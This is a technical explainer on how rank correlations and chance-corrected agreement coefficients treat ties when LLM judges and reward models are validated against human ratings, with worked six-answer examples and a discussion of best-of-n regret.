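# Agreement statistics with ties for validating LLM judges and reward models

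## How automated evaluators are validated, and where ties come from

An automated evaluator is a program that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems in place of people. Developers use these programs because AI systems write answers far faster than people can read them. To validate an evaluator, developers compare its verdicts with a reference, which is a set of human ratings or correctness checks on the same answers, and they usually summarize the comparison in a single agreement statistic. Two answers often tie in the reference, the evaluator's verdicts or both. Common agreement statistics count these ties differently, so the choice of statistic can change which of two evaluators ranks higher.

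An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade answers. Pointwise judges grade one answer at a time. Under a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model assesses an answer for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a whole number from 1 to 10. Pairwise judges compare two answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints an early pairwise prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under that prompt, the model explains its view and ends with one of three codes, which mean that the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two tie.

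A reward model does similar work without written instructions. People (or another model) compare two answers to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected, and training adjusts the reward model until chosen answers get the higher scores. The usual training formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores r_A and r_B of two answers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

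If answers A and B have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. A has a 73% chance of being preferred if its score is 1 point higher, and an 88% chance if it is 2 points higher. The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this kind of training constrains the differences between scores but not their absolute level. Because both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, a score of 3 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 3 on another.

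Much of the work on ties began with machine translation metrics, an older kind of evaluator that scores a translated sentence much as a reward model scores an answer.

### What people do with the scores

The most familiar use of automated evaluators is to rank models. A developer runs several models on the same few hundred or few thousand prompts, has the evaluator score or compare the answers, and ranks the models by their average results. Mistakes on single answers do little harm to the ranking as long as they do not favour one model over another, because they largely even out in the average.

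Best-of-n sampling is more demanding because the evaluator has to rank a few answers to the same prompt and, above all, identify the best one. The developer samples n answers, the evaluator scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The underlying model doesn't change. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use their extra computing on related techniques.

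Evaluators also supply the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model in training writes answers to a stream of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely. This repeats for thousands or even millions of batches, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The size of a score gap matters as well as its direction, because a larger gap produces a larger update. The evaluator must also stay accurate on answers that the model could not have written when training began.

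In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the next action. For language models, the policy is either the model being trained or a fixed model together with the rule that picks among its answers. RLHF and best-of-n both use an evaluator to produce a policy, and a good evaluator is one that yields a good policy.

### Validation against a reference

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. The evaluation team collects a set of outputs and has several people rate each one. It merges their ratings into one "gold label" per output, has the judge rate the same outputs, and computes how well the judge's ratings agree with the gold labels. The merging method affects the number of ties. Three ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 have a mean that can take 13 different values and a median that can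 take only five, so the same raters produce more ties under the median.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) divides the usual test sets for judges into two types. Single-rating sets have a reference score for every answer, and a judge is measured by the correlation between its scores and the reference scores. Pairwise sets have a preferred and a dispreferred answer to each prompt, and a judge is measured by accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Pairwise sets have no ties in the reference because their creators kept only pairs with a winner.

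People often report a single number because someone with ten candidate judges needs to rank them, and a confusion table for each judge does not provide a ranking. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, observes that teams often see a correlation of about 0.5 and conclude that the judge is safe to optimize against. The reported number may be a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau-b, or a chance-corrected coefficient such as weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Either one combines several kinds of agreement and error, and choosing it also determines how ties count, whether or not the person choosing realizes it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, reviewed 24 papers on LLM judges and similar evaluators and found that they almost never present the handling of ties as a deliberate choice.

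### Where ties come from

Some answers are equally good. A chatbot asked to name a color of the rainbow has seven correct replies, and there is no reason to prefer "red" to "green". *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 102 prompts of this sort. Correctness checks also produce many ties, because any two right answers tie, as do any two wrong ones. In translation, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found in *Ties Matter* that most ties in expert ratings were between translations with no errors, and they expect the number of such ties to grow as systems improve.

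A coarse scale creates ties between answers that differ. If six answers are scored on a scale of 1 to 5, at least two must share a score, however distinct they are. A finer scale still leaves many ties, because LLM judges do not use all of it. Landesberg let a GPT-5 judge give any score from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 values, which left roughly two thirds of comparable pairs tied. For most of those ties, the judge could detect a difference when it saw the two answers side by side. Landesberg had it compare 3,662 tied pairs in which the reference preferred one answer, and it picked a winner in 97.9% of them, with 78.5% accuracy.

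Raters can also declare ties themselves. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, read two anonymous answers to their own question and press one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The last two both leave the answers unordered but mean different things. LLM judges can often declare ties too. The benchmark Arena-Hard offers its judge five verdicts, with "Tie, relatively the same" in the middle, according to the prompt printed in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026). Designers can also leave out the tie option. Lambert describes early preference data on an eight-point scale that runs from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint. Raters who can declare ties do so at very different rates. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large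 Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one collection of arguments, people declared ties in 14–18% of comparisons, while one small LLM judge declared them in as many as 92%.

How useful a declared tie is depends on whether the goal is to compare systems or to choose between answers. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as evidence that the two players are equally strong. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines three sets of Arena votes in which 30–40% were draws. For the study, GPT-4.1 graded the questions behind 3,000 votes for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made almost no difference. A tie on an easy question may therefore be accurate about the two answers but give little evidence about which system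 is better. That would not matter for best-of-n, where the task is to choose between the answers.

A rater who cannot decide may have no way to record that. Guerdan and colleagues consider a form that asks whether an output is toxic and allows only yes or no. A person who finds both answers reasonable has to pick one, so the form records a firm verdict where there was none. Adding a "maybe" option would capture the doubt. In pairwise comparisons, raters often use the tie option to mean either "these are equally good" or "I can't tell". Some judges have a separate verdict for cases in which they lack the information to decide. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that dropping those cases, counting them as failures and keeping them as a separate category answer different questions, and that it is a mistake to treat the choice as routine data cleaning.

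Trained reward models, by contrast, almost never give two outputs the same score, because their scores are long decimals. Translation metrics with decimal scores also rarely tie. The two that Deutsch and colleagues examined tied on at most 1.3% of pairs, on data where the experts tied on 42% or more. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, notes that standard Bradley–Terry training often leaves a sizeable gap between two outputs that people called tied, and adopts a variant of the formula with a third outcome, the tie, to pull such gaps towards zero. Even small gaps are not exact ties, so unless someone sets a threshold below which a gap counts as a tie, a reward model will miss practically every tie in the reference and lose credit for each one under a statistic that rewards exact ties. Malik and colleagues avoid this in their rainbow-style prompts by checking whether every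 correct answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

### Counting pairs

Most of the disagreement between statistics becomes visible once the data are broken into pairs. For any two answers, the reference puts the first one lower, level or higher, and so does the evaluator, which makes nine combinations. Which answer comes first is arbitrary, so the nine cells hold only five distinct counts. Deutsch and colleagues label them with h for the human scores and m for the metric:

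| | Evaluator: first answer lower | Evaluator: tied | Evaluator: first answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference: first answer lower** | C | T_m | D |
| **Reference: tied** | T_h | T_hm | T_h |
| **Reference: first answer higher** | D | T_m | C |

C is the number of concordant pairs, which the reference and the evaluator order the same way, and D is the number of discordant pairs, which they order in opposite ways. T_h is the number of pairs tied only in the reference, T_m is the number tied only in the evaluator, and T_hm is the number tied in both.

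Take six answers to one prompt, u to z, with scores from 1 to 3:

| Answer | u | v | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The judge differs from the reference only on v, which it scores 2 instead of 1. This affects three of the 15 pairs among the six answers. Answers u and v are tied in the reference but not by the judge, so T_h = 1. The judge ties v with w and x, both of which the reference ranks above v, so T_m = 2. The pairs w–x and y–z are tied in both sets of scores, so T_hm = 2. The judge and the reference order the remaining ten pairs the same way, so C = 10 and D = 0.

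The judge is right on all 10 pairs that both it and the reference order, and on 12 of all 15 pairs when correct ties also count. A reward model that put the six answers in the correct order, but with decimal scores and no ties, would have C = 12 and T_h = 3. It would also be right on 12 of 15 pairs, even though it would identify the better answer in every pair that has one, including the two that the judge tied. The reference alone fixes how many pairs have a winner (C + D + T_m = 12 here) and how many do not (T_h + T_hm = 3). The evaluator affects only how the pairs within each group are divided among these counts, and the statistics differ in how they penalize each kind of disagreement.

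Agreement statistics can also differ in which pairs they include. Pooled agreement compares every answer with every other, even across prompts, so an evaluator's agreement rises when it gives low scores on prompts where every answer is poor. Within-prompt agreement compares only answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison best-of-n selection depends on.

### From agreement to decisions

Regret is the real quality lost by following the evaluator instead of making the best available choice. Landesberg gives a case with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that ties all four leaves the choice to chance, with an expected quality of about 0.74, so the regret is about 0.16. In the six-answer example the regret is zero, because the judge's top two, y and z, are also the best two in the reference, and its mistake is lower in the ranking. If the model had produced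 only v and w, the same judge would have tied them, and choosing at random between a 1 and a 2 would lose half a point on average. Whether a tie causes regret therefore depends on which answers are available, and no agreement statistic computed over all the pairs captures that.

In practice, too, higher agreement does not always mean a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of its day, higher scores on the benchmark RewardBench went with worse performance after RLHF. Ties in the reference cannot explain that result, since every RewardBench pair has a winner. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that accuracy on test pairs may not match how a reward model performs in best-of-n or in reinforcement learning. A developer usually has to choose an evaluator before building the policy, so the question is which statistic computed from the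 existing ratings best predicts how good that policy will be.

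## Rank correlations that count pairs: Kendall's tau and its relatives

The usual rank correlations for ratings with ties have the same numerator, C − D, the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs. In the six-answer example, C = 10 and D = 0, so the numerator is 10. The coefficients differ in their denominators. Each denominator is based on an assumption about which pairs an evaluator should have ordered, and therefore about what a tie means.

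Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed the original coefficient, which statisticians now call tau-a. Its denominator is the number of all pairs:

tau-a = (C − D) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

When neither side has ties, tau-a is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and a value of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are concordant and 20% discordant. In the example, tau-a is 10/15, or 0.67, even though the judge reverses no pairs. The other five pairs are tied on at least one side, so they count in the denominator but add nothing to the numerator.

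### Tau-a, tau-b and the meaning of a tie

Kendall (1945), in *The treatment of ties in ranking problems*, compared two ways of handling ties, one by Max Woodbury and one by "Student". Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, match the two versions to different tasks. Woodbury's version, tau-a, measures an observer's accuracy against a true ranking without ties, so an observer who ties two items has missed a real difference. Student's version, which became tau-b, measures agreement between two observers, either of whom may tie items, and treats neither ranking as the truth.

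Tau-a scores a tied pair as zero because a coin flip would order it correctly half the time. Urbano and Marrero illustrate this with six items in a known order, three of which the evaluator ties. The six ways to break that tie give tau values of 0.6, 0.47, 0.47, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.2. Their average is 0.4, which is also tau-a with the tie left in place. So tau-a is the expected correlation when the evaluator's ties are broken at random, although a single random ordering in this example could give anything from 0.2 to 0.6. In *Quantifying Uncertainty due to Ties in Rank Correlation Coefficients*, Tsatsanis (2025) studies this uncertainty for ties that hide a real order.

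Most references for judges contain ties, which violates the assumption that the true order has none. The reference in the example ties three of its 15 pairs, so even a judge that copied it exactly would have a tau-a of only 12/15, or 0.80.

Tau-b has a denominator that allows for ties on both sides. To derive it, give each pair of answers two numbers. Let a be +1 if the reference scores the first answer higher, −1 if it scores it lower, and 0 if it ties them, and let b be the same for the evaluator. The product ab is +1 for a concordant pair, −1 for a discordant pair and 0 if either side has a tie, so the products add up to C − D. An ordinary correlation divides such a sum by the square root of (sum of a²) × (sum of b²). Since a² is 1 whenever the reference orders the pair, the first sum is the number of pairs that the reference orders, C + D + T_m. The second is the number that the evaluator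 orders, C + D + T_h. This gives

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_m)(C + D + T_h)]

The reference orders 12 pairs in the example and the judge orders 11, so tau-b is 10/√(12 × 11), or 0.87. It is higher than tau-a because its denominator leaves out the two pairs tied on both sides and counts each of the three pairs tied on one side in only one of the two factors.

### Somers' D

Using only one of those factors at a time gives Somers' D. Somers (1962), in *A Similarity between Goodman and Kruskal's Tau and Kendall's Tau*, introduced a pair of asymmetric coefficients, and another paper that Robert Somers published the same year is the usual citation for the measure. The documentation of the statistics package SAS describes Somers' D as a modification of tau-b that corrects only for ties on the independent variable. Either the reference or the evaluator can play that part:

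Somers' D given the reference = (C − D) / (C + D + T_m) = 10/12 = 0.83

Somers' D given the evaluator = (C − D) / (C + D + T_h) = 10/11 = 0.91

(The D on the right is still the number of discordant pairs.)

Given the reference, the coefficient covers only the pairs where the reference has a winner. An evaluator's tie on such a pair counts as a missed difference and scores zero, halfway between right and wrong. Pairs tied in the reference don't count, whatever the evaluator does with them. The coefficient carries the same information as half-credit accuracy, which is the share of these pairs the evaluator gets right when each of its ties counts as half right. The judge has ten right and two ties, so its half-credit accuracy is 11/12, or 0.92, which matches the (1 + 0.83)/2 computed from its coefficient. The two statistics always rank evaluators identically on the same set of pairs.

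Conditioned on the evaluator, the coefficient covers only the pairs where the evaluator has a preference, and it measures how far to trust that preference. The judge's ties therefore don't lower its score. The score drops slightly because one of the judge's 11 preferences, between u and v, is on a pair tied in the reference.

Tau-b is the geometric mean of the two versions of Somers' D, with the sign of C − D. In the example, it is √(0.83 × 0.91) = 0.87. Tau-b combines how many real differences the evaluator finds with how reliable its preferences are, so evaluators that differ greatly on these two measures can have similar values. An evaluator that often gives ties, for example, may miss many real differences but be reliable when it does prefer one item.

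Anyone computing Somers' D has to check which variable goes first. SciPy, the Python library for scientific computing, treats the first ranking as the row variable, as SAS and R do. According to SciPy's documentation, the original paper did the opposite. Here, entering the reference first gives 0.83, and entering it second gives 0.91.

### Tau-c and gamma

Alan Stuart's tau-c, from 1953, starts from the fact that a short scale makes some ties unavoidable. Let n be the number of answers and k the number of distinct scores on whichever side uses fewer. A scale with k levels orders the most pairs when the answers spread evenly over the levels, and it then orders n²(k − 1)/(2k) of them. Tau-c divides C − D by that maximum:

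tau-c = 2(C − D) / [n²(k − 1)/k]

With six answers and three levels, the maximum is 12 pairs, so tau-c is 10/12, or 0.83. It equals Somers' D given the reference only because this reference puts two answers on each level. If the reference put four answers on one level and one on each of the others, it would order nine pairs, but the denominator of tau-c would still be 12.

Deutsch and colleagues give this formula without the factor 2, and the tau-c values in their worked example are half of Stuart's. Without the 2, the judge would get 0.42 and an exact copy of the reference would get only 0.5, although tau-c is designed to be able to reach 1. The omission may have arisen because some statistics packages count each pair twice, once in each order, and formulas for doubled counts don't need the 2.

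Gamma, which Goodman and Kruskal (1954), in *Measures of Association for Cross Classifications*, proposed for ordered categories, leaves out every pair with a tie on either side:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma "ignores tied pairs", according to SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, so a tie counts the same as a missing answer. The judge is right on all ten pairs that both sides order, so its gamma is 1.

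A judge can therefore raise gamma by tying answers instead of ranking them. Suppose the judge merges its top two levels, so that u scores 1 and the other five answers all score 2. Only four pairs are now untied in both the judge's scores and the reference scores. All four are concordant, so gamma is still 1. But five answers now tie for first place, and a random choice among them has an expected reference score of 2.2, although two of them score 3. Tau-b falls from 0.87 to 0.52, and Somers' D given the reference falls from 0.83 to 0.33.

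Merging levels is an extreme change, but every rating scale has arbitrary cut-offs. Agresti (1976), in *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association*, divided a bivariate normal distribution into different grids of categories and checked how stable each coefficient was. Tau-b was usually more stable than tau-c, gamma and three extensions of Spearman's correlation. This is a good reason to prefer tau-b for describing the association between two coarse ratings, but it doesn't show which coefficient best identifies an evaluator that picks good answers.

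### Shared ties, constant scores and scores without ties

The table gives every coefficient for five possible evaluators of the same six answers, whose reference scores are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3.

| Evaluator's scores for u to z | Tau-a | Tau-b | Tau-c | Gamma | Somers' D given the reference | Somers' D given the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge: 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
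| Copy of the reference: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct order, no ties: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Two-level judge: 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Constant: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0 | undefined |

None of these coefficients counts a shared tie as agreement, since T_hm never appears in a numerator. The copy of the reference reproduces all three of its ties and the evaluator without ties reproduces none, but both have a tau-a of 0.80. Tau-b is lower for the evaluator without ties because it orders three pairs that the reference ties, which enlarges its denominator.

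Deutsch and colleagues give a sharper example, in which the reference scores for six outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it finds all six ties but reverses the last pair. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it orders every untied pair correctly but misses all six ties. Their tau-b values are almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues object that the first metric deserves a much better score, because it gets only one of the 15 pairs wrong and the second gets six wrong. For best-of-n, however, the second metric is preferable if higher scores are better, because it picks the best output and the first picks the second-best.

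Constant scores make tau-b undefined, because one factor in its denominator is zero. With correctness checks, this happens on every prompt where the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. *A New Correlation Coefficient for Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (2018) recounts Edward Emond and David Mason's objection that comparing an all-tied ranking with itself also gives 0/0, although the two rankings agree completely. Urbano and Marrero think an undefined value is appropriate when comparing two observers, because there is no pair on which to measure their agreement. When one of the rankings is the truth, an observer who ties everything gets a tau-a of 0, the same as guessing. Evaluation code tends to drop prompts with an undefined tau-b from the average, and an evaluator can exploit this by tying answers that are hard for it to judge.

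An evaluator without ties cannot reach a tau-b of 1 when the reference has ties. At best it orders every pair correctly that the reference orders. If the reference ties a share t of all N pairs, then C is (1 − t)N and the evaluator orders all N, so the highest possible value is

(1 − t)N / √[(1 − t)N × N] = √(1 − t)

In the six-answer example, t is 3/15 and the ceiling is 0.89, barely above the 0.87 of a judge that misses two real differences. In the English–German translation data of Deutsch and colleagues, experts tied 53% of pairs, which lowers the ceiling to 0.69. The ceiling can be even lower when the reference is a correctness check. If one of ten sampled answers is right, 36 of the 45 pairs tie, and a reward model that puts the right answer first has a tau-b of at most 0.45. If five of the ten are right, the ceiling is 0.75. The same reward model can therefore seem worse on hard prompts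 only because more pairs tie in the reference. Somers' D given the reference is 1 at each of these ceilings.

### Ties as positions in a ranking

Kendall noted in 1945 that tied objects may really be indistinguishable. Tau-a and tau-b don't cover that possibility, and Urbano and Marrero left it for later work. *The Definition of a New Correlation Variant for Rankings With Ties* (Gazeel, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, gives the example of two juries awarding points at a skating competition. If a jury gives two skaters the same total, it has judged them equal, and a second jury that also ties them agrees with it.

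Emond and Mason's coefficient, tau-x, follows this view. An item scores +1 against another if it ranks ahead of it or level with it, and −1 if it ranks behind. A tied pair therefore scores +1 in both directions, where tau-b would use 0. Multiplying the scores from two rankings and averaging over both directions gives +1 for a pair that both rankings order the same way or both tie, −1 for a reversed pair, and 0 for a pair that only one ranking ties. In pair counts,

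tau-x = (C + T_hm − D) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

Tau-x is 1 for the copy of the reference, and it is defined even for constant scores. It is 12/15, or 0.80, for both the original judge and the evaluator with the correct order and no ties, although only the judge misses any real differences. In best-of-n selection, inventing a difference between equally good answers is harmless, but missing a real difference can lead to a worse choice, so a statistic that penalizes both errors equally is a poor guide.

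Tau-x also has drawbacks at the low end of its scale. The constant evaluator in the table scores 0.20 because it ties every pair, including the three that are tied in the reference. A completely tied ranking never scores below zero, and it scores above zero whenever the other ranking has any ties. Gazeel, who derives the same formula from a list of requirements, saw only values above zero for such rankings in synthetic data and notes that this may be unwanted. A ranking that contains ties also doesn't score −1 against its reverse, because the tied pairs still agree. For five items with one tied pair in the middle, the value is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8.

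Tau-x is a rescaled version of a distance between rankings that the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959. The distance adds 2 for every pair that the two rankings put in opposite order and 1 for every pair that only one of them ties. The original judge is at distance 3 from the reference, and there are 15 pairs, so its tau-x is 1 − 3/15 = 0.80.

Ronald Fagin and colleagues made the price of a tie adjustable. Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, write two of their distances in pair counts, which in the notation used here are

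K^(p) = D + p(T_h + T_m)

K_Haus = D + max(T_h, T_m)

The penalty p lies between 0 and 1. At p = ½, a one-sided tie adds half as much to K^(p) as a reversal does, and K^(p) is half of Kemeny's distance. At p = 1, it adds as much as a reversal, and K^(p) is the number of pairs counted as wrong in three-way pairwise accuracy.

Three rankings of the answers A, B and C show why p should not be below ½. The first runs A, B, C, the second runs B, A, C, and the third ties A and B ahead of C. The two rankings without ties differ by one reversal, so they are 1 apart, and each is p away from the ranking with the tie. If p is less than ½, the two distances to the tied ranking add up to less than 1, which breaks the triangle inequality that any metric must satisfy. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) reports that K^(p) is a metric for p from ½ to 1, a "near metric" for smaller positive values, and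 not a distance at p = 0. At p = 0 the original judge and the reference would be zero apart despite their different ties, because pairs tied in only one ranking add nothing to the distance. Gamma also ignores these pairs, which is why the judge's gamma is 1. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) shows that a near metric satisfies a relaxed triangle inequality and stays within constant multiples of a true metric.

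Tau-b fails the same test. If 1 − tau-b were used as a distance, the tied ranking would be 0.18 from each of the other two rankings, but those two would be 0.67 apart, which is more than 0.18 + 0.18.

Gazeel requires that a one-sided tie be penalized no more than a reversal and that the triangle inequality hold, which gives the same range for the penalty. Gazeel chooses ½ because random rankings then score close to zero on average, at least for longer lists. For true ties, Urbano and Marrero suggest counting any one-sided tie as discordant, which corresponds to p = 1.

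K_Haus, the Hausdorff distance, treats a ranking with ties as the set of all full orders that break those ties. It takes the distance from each order in either set to the nearest order in the other, and returns the largest of these distances. It is always between K^(½) and twice K^(½). *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* proves more generally that the metrics it proposes for such rankings lie within constant multiples of each other. These metrics can still differ on which of two evaluators is closer to the reference. Under K^(½), the original judge and the evaluator without ties are both 1.5 from the reference. Under the Hausdorff distance, the judge is at 2 and the evaluator without ties is at 3, although only the judge ever misses a better answer.

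The triangle inequality matters most when merging several raters' rankings into one reference by finding the ranking with the smallest total distance to all of them. When comparing evaluators against an existing reference, the penalty for each kind of tie matters more. These distances also require that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Ties defined by a threshold can violate this requirement. With scores of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 and a threshold of 0.05, the middle answer ties with both others, but they do not tie with each other. Urbano and Marrero identify this as an obstacle to rank correlations with adjustable thresholds, though a statistic that only counts pairs can still handle such ties.

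### Spearman's correlation and the top of the ranking

Spearman's rank correlation replaces scores with ranks and computes the Pearson correlation between them. An answer three places off lowers the correlation more than an answer one place off, so the five pair counts aren't enough to compute it. Tied answers usually share the average of the ranks they occupy. The judge's v, w and x take up ranks 2, 3 and 4, so each gets rank 3. In the reference, u and v each get rank 1.5. Spearman's correlation is 0.90 for the judge and 0.96 for the evaluator with the correct order and no ties. Switching from tau-b to Spearman solves none of the three problems above. Shared ties still get no separate credit, an evaluator without ties still cannot reach 1 against a reference that has them, and constant scores still leave the coefficient undefined.

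Kendall's tau and its relatives also give every pair the same weight, whether it involves the two best answers or the two worst, but for best-of-n the top of the ranking matters far more. The AP correlation, which Urbano and Marrero extend to ties, is a version of Kendall's tau weighted towards the top. It measures how often a random item from the evaluator's ranking, other than the first, is in the right order relative to a random item ranked above it. Suppose the true order is A to F and an evaluator returns C, A, B, D, F, E. Kendall's tau is 0.6, but the AP correlation is only 0.32, mainly because the evaluator wrongly ranks C first.

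The position of ties matters in the same way. In one of Urbano and Marrero's illustrations, a ranking without ties has a tau of 0.891 and an AP correlation of 0.883. With ties near the bottom, tau-a is 0.874 and the corresponding AP correlation is 0.873. With ties near the top instead, tau-a is only slightly lower, at 0.866, but the AP correlation falls to 0.788.

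## Agreement coefficients that correct for chance: kappa, weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Rank correlations measure association, meaning whether answers with higher reference scores also tend to get higher scores from the evaluator. They don't measure whether the scores are the same. Suppose a judge gives the six answers 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, each one point above the reference. Its tau-b is 1 because its order and ties are all correct, but none of its scores are right. Coefficients of agreement compare the scores themselves, and by that standard this judge is poor.

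The extra point matters only for some uses. It does no harm in best-of-n, because the same answers still rank highest. In RLHF it mostly cancels, because the optimizer compares each score with an average. But a developer who publishes only answers that score at least 3 would publish w and x, which deserve a 2, and any report of the model's average quality would be a point too high.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustration in which a judge scores 0.3 points lower than people do and reaches a correlation of 0.95 with them but a kappa of only 0.45. The paper also tests 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers that three people had each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Of the 54, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human average. Only 27 also passed a test based on kappa, which required a judge to agree with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. The two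 measures hardly differed for picking the best judge, though, since the same five judges led on both.

### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort items into unordered categories. Let p_o be the share of items that both raters put in the same category. Let p_e be the share expected by chance, if each rater used every category as often as before but assigned it without looking at the items. Then

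kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The original judge of the six answers, whose scores are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, matches the reference on five of them, so p_o is 5/6. The reference uses each score twice. The judge uses 1 once, 2 three times and 3 twice. The chance that both give a 1 is therefore 2/6 × 1/6, and adding the corresponding products for 2 and 3 gives

p_e = (2 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 2) / 36 = 12/36 = 0.33

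Kappa is (0.83 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.75.

This calculation doesn't compare answers with each other, so it uses none of the five pair counts. Ties still affect the result through p_e. If the judge gives each score as often as the reference does, p_e is the probability that two reference scores drawn at random are the same, which in a large set is close to the share of tied pairs. More ties in the reference therefore raise the agreement expected by chance, and each disagreement then lowers kappa by more. With 100 answers, one disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.015 if p_e is 0.33 and by 0.1 if p_e is 0.9.

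Kappa also requires both raters to use the same scale. A reward model's decimal scores almost never equal a human score of 1, 2 or 3, so its kappa would be about zero however well it ranked the answers. An evaluation team first has to group the reward model's scores into levels or convert them into verdicts on pairs.

### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats a 2 in place of a 3 as just as bad as a 1 in place of a 3. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, let the cost of a disagreement depend on its size:

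weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed cost) / (average cost expected by chance)

Weighted kappa usually uses either linear weights, which make the penalty for a disagreement equal to the distance between the scores, or quadratic weights, which make it equal to the squared distance. If every disagreement has a penalty of 1, weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa. Multiplying all the penalties by the same number doesn't change the coefficient. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt write the coefficient with credits between 0 and 1 instead of penalties, which is equivalent.

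The original judge is one point off on one answer, so its observed cost is 1/6 under all three systems. The expected cost comes from comparing each of the six reference scores with each of the six judge scores. Over those 36 combinations, 24 disagree, the distances add up to 30, and the squared distances add up to 42. That gives

ordinary kappa = 1 − (1/6) / (24/36) = 0.75

linear kappa = 1 − (1/6) / (30/36) = 0.80

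quadratic kappa = 1 − (1/6) / (42/36) = 0.86

The judge's single mistake receives the same penalty under each weighting. The judge's kappa rises only because a random judge would do worse under heavier weights, so a quadratic kappa of 0.80 is a weaker result than an ordinary kappa of 0.80.

Quadratic kappa is close to a correlation. Joseph Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that it converges, as the number of items grows, to a form of the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items, with any gap between the raters' averages counted as error. For the six answers the two are still slightly apart, at 0.86 and 0.88. A formula in de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, makes the relation clear:

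quadratic kappa = 2s₁₂ / [s₁² + s₂² + (n/(n − 1))(m₁ − m₂)²]

Here s₁₂ is the covariance of the two sets of scores, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, m₁ and m₂ are their means, and n is the number of items. Quadratic kappa equals Pearson's correlation if the means and variances are equal, and a difference in either lowers it. The judge that is one point too generous correlates perfectly with the reference and has the same variance, 0.8, but the squared gap between the means adds 1.2 to the denominator. Its quadratic kappa is therefore 1.6/2.8, or 0.57.

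De Raadt and colleagues also describe a real case in which two observers rated the same teacher on 35 items with a four-point scale. Ordinary kappa was 0.61, linear kappa 0.68, quadratic kappa 0.77 and Pearson's correlation 0.83. The observers disagreed on eight items, and the first observer was one point more generous on all eight. They never put two items in opposite orders, so gamma would be 1. The higher numbers are the ones to use for judging whether the observers see the same strengths and weaknesses, but the lower ones are more relevant to setting a pass mark.

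Critics of weighted kappa object that the weights are arbitrary and that studies with different weights aren't comparable. Some psychometricians advise against using it unless a well-established theory supplies the weights. De Raadt and colleagues found that, on both simulated and real ratings, quadratic kappa often led to the same conclusion about reliability as Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients and an intraclass correlation. But the coefficients differed more when agreement was high, as it is when a developer is choosing among several good judges.

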